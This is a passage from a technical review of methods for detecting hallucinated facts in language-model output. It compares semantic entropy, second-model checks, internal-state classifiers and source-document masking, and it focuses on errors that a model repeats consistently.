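| A guess, at its first mention | Usually changes | Usually changes |
| A guess that the text has already stated | Usually stays the same | Usually changes |
| A false answer the model always gives | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| A true answer the model always gives | Stays the same | Stays the same |

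A tester who only compares the model's answers with each other can't distinguish a false answer that never changes from a true one.

### How often models repeat the same wrong answer

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these answers self-consistent errors. In their test, a model first answers a question at temperature 0. If the answer is wrong, the model answers 15 more times at temperature 0.5, and a classifier checks whether the answers imply each other. The error is self-consistent only if all 16 answers mean the same thing.

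The test is strict, since a model that gives a wrong answer with probability 0.95 repeats it in all 15 samples only 46% of the time. But the low temperature makes answers vary less. If the model is choosing between two one-token answers, a probability of 0.95 at temperature 0.5 corresponds to 0.81 at temperature 1. Five samples at temperature 1 would include the other answer 64% of the time. A higher temperature could therefore expose some of these errors, though it would make true answers vary more too.

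Tan and colleagues applied the test to nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, meaning wrong answers that vary between samples. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly, so they make up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

The number of self-consistent errors can stay the same as models get larger even if the errors themselves change. A larger model may correct some of a smaller model's errors but repeat a wrong answer to other questions on which the smaller model's answers varied. If a reference answer is wrong, a model that consistently gives the correct answer would also be marked as making a self-consistent error, and improving the model could not remove it. Tan and colleagues don't establish what causes these errors, but they suggest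 common misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training.

The SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues gives a rough upper limit on the share of wrong answers that are self-consistent in more recent models, because a self-consistent error should always pass a check that compares two answers. At most about a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were self-consistent, and at most two thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5.

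### How detectors score on these errors

To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built separate test sets for the two types of error, each with equal numbers of wrong and right answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
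| Internal-state classifier trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails to detect these errors almost by definition. They are chosen because all their samples agree, so they have almost no entropy, while the samples for some true answers vary. If every false answer and 92% of the true ones had zero entropy, the AUROC would be 0.46, because ties count as half.

The other detectors also did worse, which is more informative because they don't compare answers. Asking the model whether its answer was true, and using the probability it gave to "True", still worked to some extent. Averaged over four models and two question sets, this method's AUROC on self-consistent errors was 0.66, against 0.46 for semantic entropy. A model whose answer never changes may still show some sign that the answer is wrong.

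Real errors are a mixture of both types. If a share c of them is self-consistent, and the true answers are similar in both test sets, then semantic entropy's overall score is

AUROC = 0.88 × (1 − c) + 0.46 × c

This gives 0.84 when a tenth of the errors are self-consistent and 0.67 when half are. As c rises, semantic entropy becomes worse at detecting the errors that remain, even if it still detects inconsistent ones equally well.

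### What this implies for blanks

Tan and colleagues tested short questions rather than fill-in-the-blank prompts, so what follows is an inference. If a model gives the same wrong birthplace in 16 answers out of 16, it will probably also write that birthplace in a blank. Hiding every mention of the birthplace or refilling the blank more times won't help detect the error.

Rewording the question might expose a few of these errors, because they are defined by repeated answers to one fixed question, and a fill-in-the-blank probe is a different prompt. But rewording mainly changes answers that the model was already unsure of, so the effect is likely to be small.

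Asking about a related fact, as in cross-examination, is more promising, but it works only if the model gets the related fact right.

### Asking a second model

Even if a model's answers never change, they can conflict with a second model's answers. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

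The other 90.4% can include questions that Llama sometimes got wrong in the same way. A tester who asks Llama only once would therefore see a matching error somewhat more often than 9.6% of the time.

The second model also makes mistakes. Suppose that 20% of the statements a model always repeats are false, and that a second model agrees with 80% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. Its agreement raises the probability that a statement is true from 80% to 97%, but when it disagrees, the statement is false only 53% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to look the fact up, but not to replace the statement with the second model's answer.

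Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, measured how much a second model adds to self-consistency checks in general. They first estimated the best any method could do using only the first model's answers. They sampled ten answers to each question, had a classifier score how strongly each answer implied each of the others, and trained a neural network to predict errors from those scores. The best existing methods predicted errors nearly as well as the trained network, so there is probably little to gain from better ways of comparing the same ten answers.

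They then sampled ten answers from a second model and combined two measures of disagreement:

score = (1 − λ) × D(within the first model) + λ × D(between the models)

Each D is 1 minus the average implication score, and λ sets the weight of the second model. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the AUROC rose by up to 0.10 on average on TriviaQA and on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The gain on Natural Questions was 0.07. A second model weaker than the first could also help if its weight wasn't too high.

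Xue and colleagues also designed a two-stage version that consults the second model less often. The program accepts the first model's answers if they agree closely, rejects them if they vary widely, and consults the second model only for cases in between. If the first model consistently gives the same wrong answer, the program therefore accepts it without consulting the second model.

The two-stage version doesn't save much computation either, because keeping 95% of the improvement still required running Llama 3 70B on 72% to 87% of the questions. A tester who is mainly worried about self-consistent errors should instead send the most consistent answers to the second model, although most of those will be true.

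### Errors that models share

A second model is less useful for catching errors if it learned the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the wrong answers that pairs of models gave to multiple-choice questions. When both models are wrong, picking at random among three wrong options would make them agree a third of the time. Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B agreed 97% of the time, which is unsurprising because they are closely related.

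Models agreed more on wrong answers if they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers. This is inconvenient for a tester, who would normally want the second model to be as accurate as possible.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote didn't show which one.

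The 87% is compatible with the 9.6% from Tan and colleagues. It covers only cases where all the compared models were wrong, whereas the 9.6% is a share of all the questions the first model consistently got wrong, including those the second got right. Multiple-choice questions also make matches more likely, because they have few wrong options.

Shared errors weaken the evidence from agreement. In the example above, suppose the second model is also wrong about half of the false statements and gives the same wrong answer in 87% of those cases. It then agrees with 43.5% of the false statements, and its agreement raises the probability of truth from 80% to only 88%, instead of 97%.

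### Reading the model's internal state

An internal-state classifier learns to recognise false statements from a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. The simplest kind is linear. For each token, it calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer, w and b are learned from examples, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training requires access to the network and many statements that someone has already checked, so the method is not a black-box probe.

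Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained classifiers to flag false names, dates, citations and similar details while a model writes. For the training data, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled the details in long answers from five models. A stronger version of the classifier uses LoRA, a technique that adds a small set of trainable weights to the model itself. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

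| Detector | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear classifier | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Classifier with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The semantic entropy scores on long answers are the closest evidence on how well a single-blank probe would work on these texts. Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before a detail, had the model continue it ten times and computed the semantic entropy of the continuations. The text before the detail stayed in the model's context, as it does in a single-blank probe. When they allowed false alarms on 10% of the true details, semantic entropy caught 39% of the false ones in the long factual answers, and the classifier with LoRA caught 72%.

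A real blank could do better, because it specifies the relation to fill in and the tester compares the refill with the original detail. Continuations can differ from each other even when the original is true. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about an actress "appearing in films such as", where any of her films could come next. A blank after those words would have the same problem.

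Obeso and colleagues also asked each model directly whether a sentence in its own answer contained a hallucination, with the whole conversation in view. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on short trivia answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training the models for this task barely improved the results. The visible text may have influenced the judgements, but the long answers also covered different material, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause of their lower scores.

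The classifiers performed about as well on other models' text as on text from the model they were trained on, with AUROCs typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of each other. A tester could therefore use an open model as a second-model check on text from a commercial model whose activations the tester can't access. Larger models made better detectors.

### What the classifiers miss

Self-consistent errors are also harder for classifiers to detect. On the SciQ test, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors was 0.79 when Tan and colleagues trained the classifier on SciQ and 0.73 when they trained it on TriviaQA. When they combined it with a second classifier that read Qwen2.5-14B's activations as that model processed the same answers, the AUROC rose to 0.87 and 0.83, respectively.

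The choice of second model made some difference. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, the original classifier scored 0.825, and adding a second model gave these results:

| Second model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.879 |

Tan and colleagues recommend a larger model from a different family, though in this comparison size mattered more than family.

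Even the best classifiers miss many errors. In long answers, those using LoRA caught about 70% of false details at a false-alarm rate of 10%. If a text contains 100 names and dates, 20 of them false, such a classifier would catch about 14 of the false ones, miss about 6 and wrongly flag about 8 true ones.

The labels are another limitation. A human checker agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 details. In a test with 904 planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of them but also marked 16% of the unchanged details as false. Obeso and colleagues also counted details as false when Claude couldn't verify them, so the classifiers may partly have learned to flag obscure facts.

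They also point out that some errors have no single false detail to flag. A sentence can name a real scientist and a real university but wrongly say that she taught there.

### How consistency methods compare with other detectors

The benchmark *OpenHalDet*, by Li and colleagues, is the broadest recent comparison, with tasks ranging from answering questions to writing code. The table shows average AUROCs on its question-answering tasks for seven of the 16 methods. SAPLMA and CCS both use the model's activations, but SAPLMA learns from labelled answers, while CCS looks for a pattern that separates a statement from its opposite.

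| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment classifier | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
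| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| CCS | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The token probabilities of a single answer beat SelfCheckGPT on all four models, the reverse of what Manakul and colleagues found with GPT-3. For the two Qwen3 models, asking about the answer worked much better than either consistency method. Li and colleagues scored the response to that question by the probability of "False", which requires more than black-box access.

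Access to activations doesn't guarantee a good detector. SAPLMA was among the best, but CCS was often close to guessing. On Qwen3 8B, black-box methods averaged 0.61 across all tasks, while methods that use token probabilities and methods that use activations both averaged 0.65. On Llama 3.2 3B, all three groups averaged about 0.66.

SAPLMA also had an advantage in this test because Li and colleagues trained it on labelled examples from each dataset and tested it on other examples from the same dataset, while the consistency methods had no training. The drop that Tan and colleagues saw when they trained and tested on different question sets suggests that SAPLMA would do worse on unfamiliar material.

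Semantic entropy did much worse here than the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported. A larger share of newer models' errors may be self-consistent, which would lower the score, but Li and colleagues also used different tasks and five samples instead of ten. Their results don't show which of these differences mattered.

*HalluEntity* compares five scores based on token probabilities, using 157 ChatGPT biographies in which every word or short phrase has a label. With probabilities from Llama 3 8B, the plain token probability had an AUROC of 0.57, while the best score, Focus, reached 0.78. The choice of score generally mattered more than which of 17 models supplied the probabilities. *HalluEntity* can't be used to rank the consistency methods, because those methods don't score each word or phrase separately.

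Focus adds part of the uncertainty of earlier words to each later word, giving more weight to the words the model attends to most. The idea resembles Munakata and colleagues' Snowballing Correction. Focus helps because false details are most common near the ends of sentences, where models tend to be overconfident. In the last six words of a sentence, 36% were false, compared with 9% in the first six. But Focus also flags many true names. At the threshold with the best F1, its precision was 38% and its recall 66%.

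### Refilling from a source document

A reliable document can expose an error that every model repeats. Chakrabarti, who studied how false claims follow one another, likewise called for checks against something outside the model. Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, combine such a check with blanks. Their method is for text based on a document, such as a news summary:

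1. The program hides one token of the summary and gives the rest, along with the document, to ModernBERT, a small model trained to restore masked words.
2. It finds the token in the document that best fits the gap, according to the model's numerical representations of both.
3. If even the best fit is poor, it flags the hidden token as unsupported.

Yamada and Arase first trained ModernBERT on about 8,000 answers and summaries in which people had marked the unsupported parts.

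All the candidates for the gap come from the document, so a false detail can't pass just because the summary repeats it, as it can in a single-blank probe. But the rest of the summary is still part of the input and can affect which token fits best.

On answers to questions, the method found 83% of the false text with a precision of 41%. On news summaries, it found 38% with a precision of 43%. LettuceDetect, a classifier that uses the same ModernBERT model but labels each token directly, had a higher F1 on both tasks (64.4% against 54.8% on answers). Unlike LettuceDetect, masking also shows which part of the document is relevant.

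The method found 76% to 83% of the text that the document didn't support but only 16% to 18% of the text that contradicted it. A contradiction usually has a close counterpart in the document, so the blank seems to have a good match. In one example, the document said that a pharmacists' association opposed certain laws, but the answer said it had urged them. The program found a strong match for "urged" and did not flag the error.

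A self-contradiction probe might handle such cases better. Yamada and Arase score how well a token from the document fits the gap, but don't check whether it conflicts with the hidden token. A tester could instead have a language model refill the blank from the document and then ask a judge whether the two versions can both be true. Their experiment didn't include this method.

Any check of this kind also needs a suitable document, and for a biography written from memory, the tester may not find one. The document may leave out a true detail, which the program will tend to flag. If the document wrongly says that the chemist was born in Lyon, a refill based on it will match the model's error.
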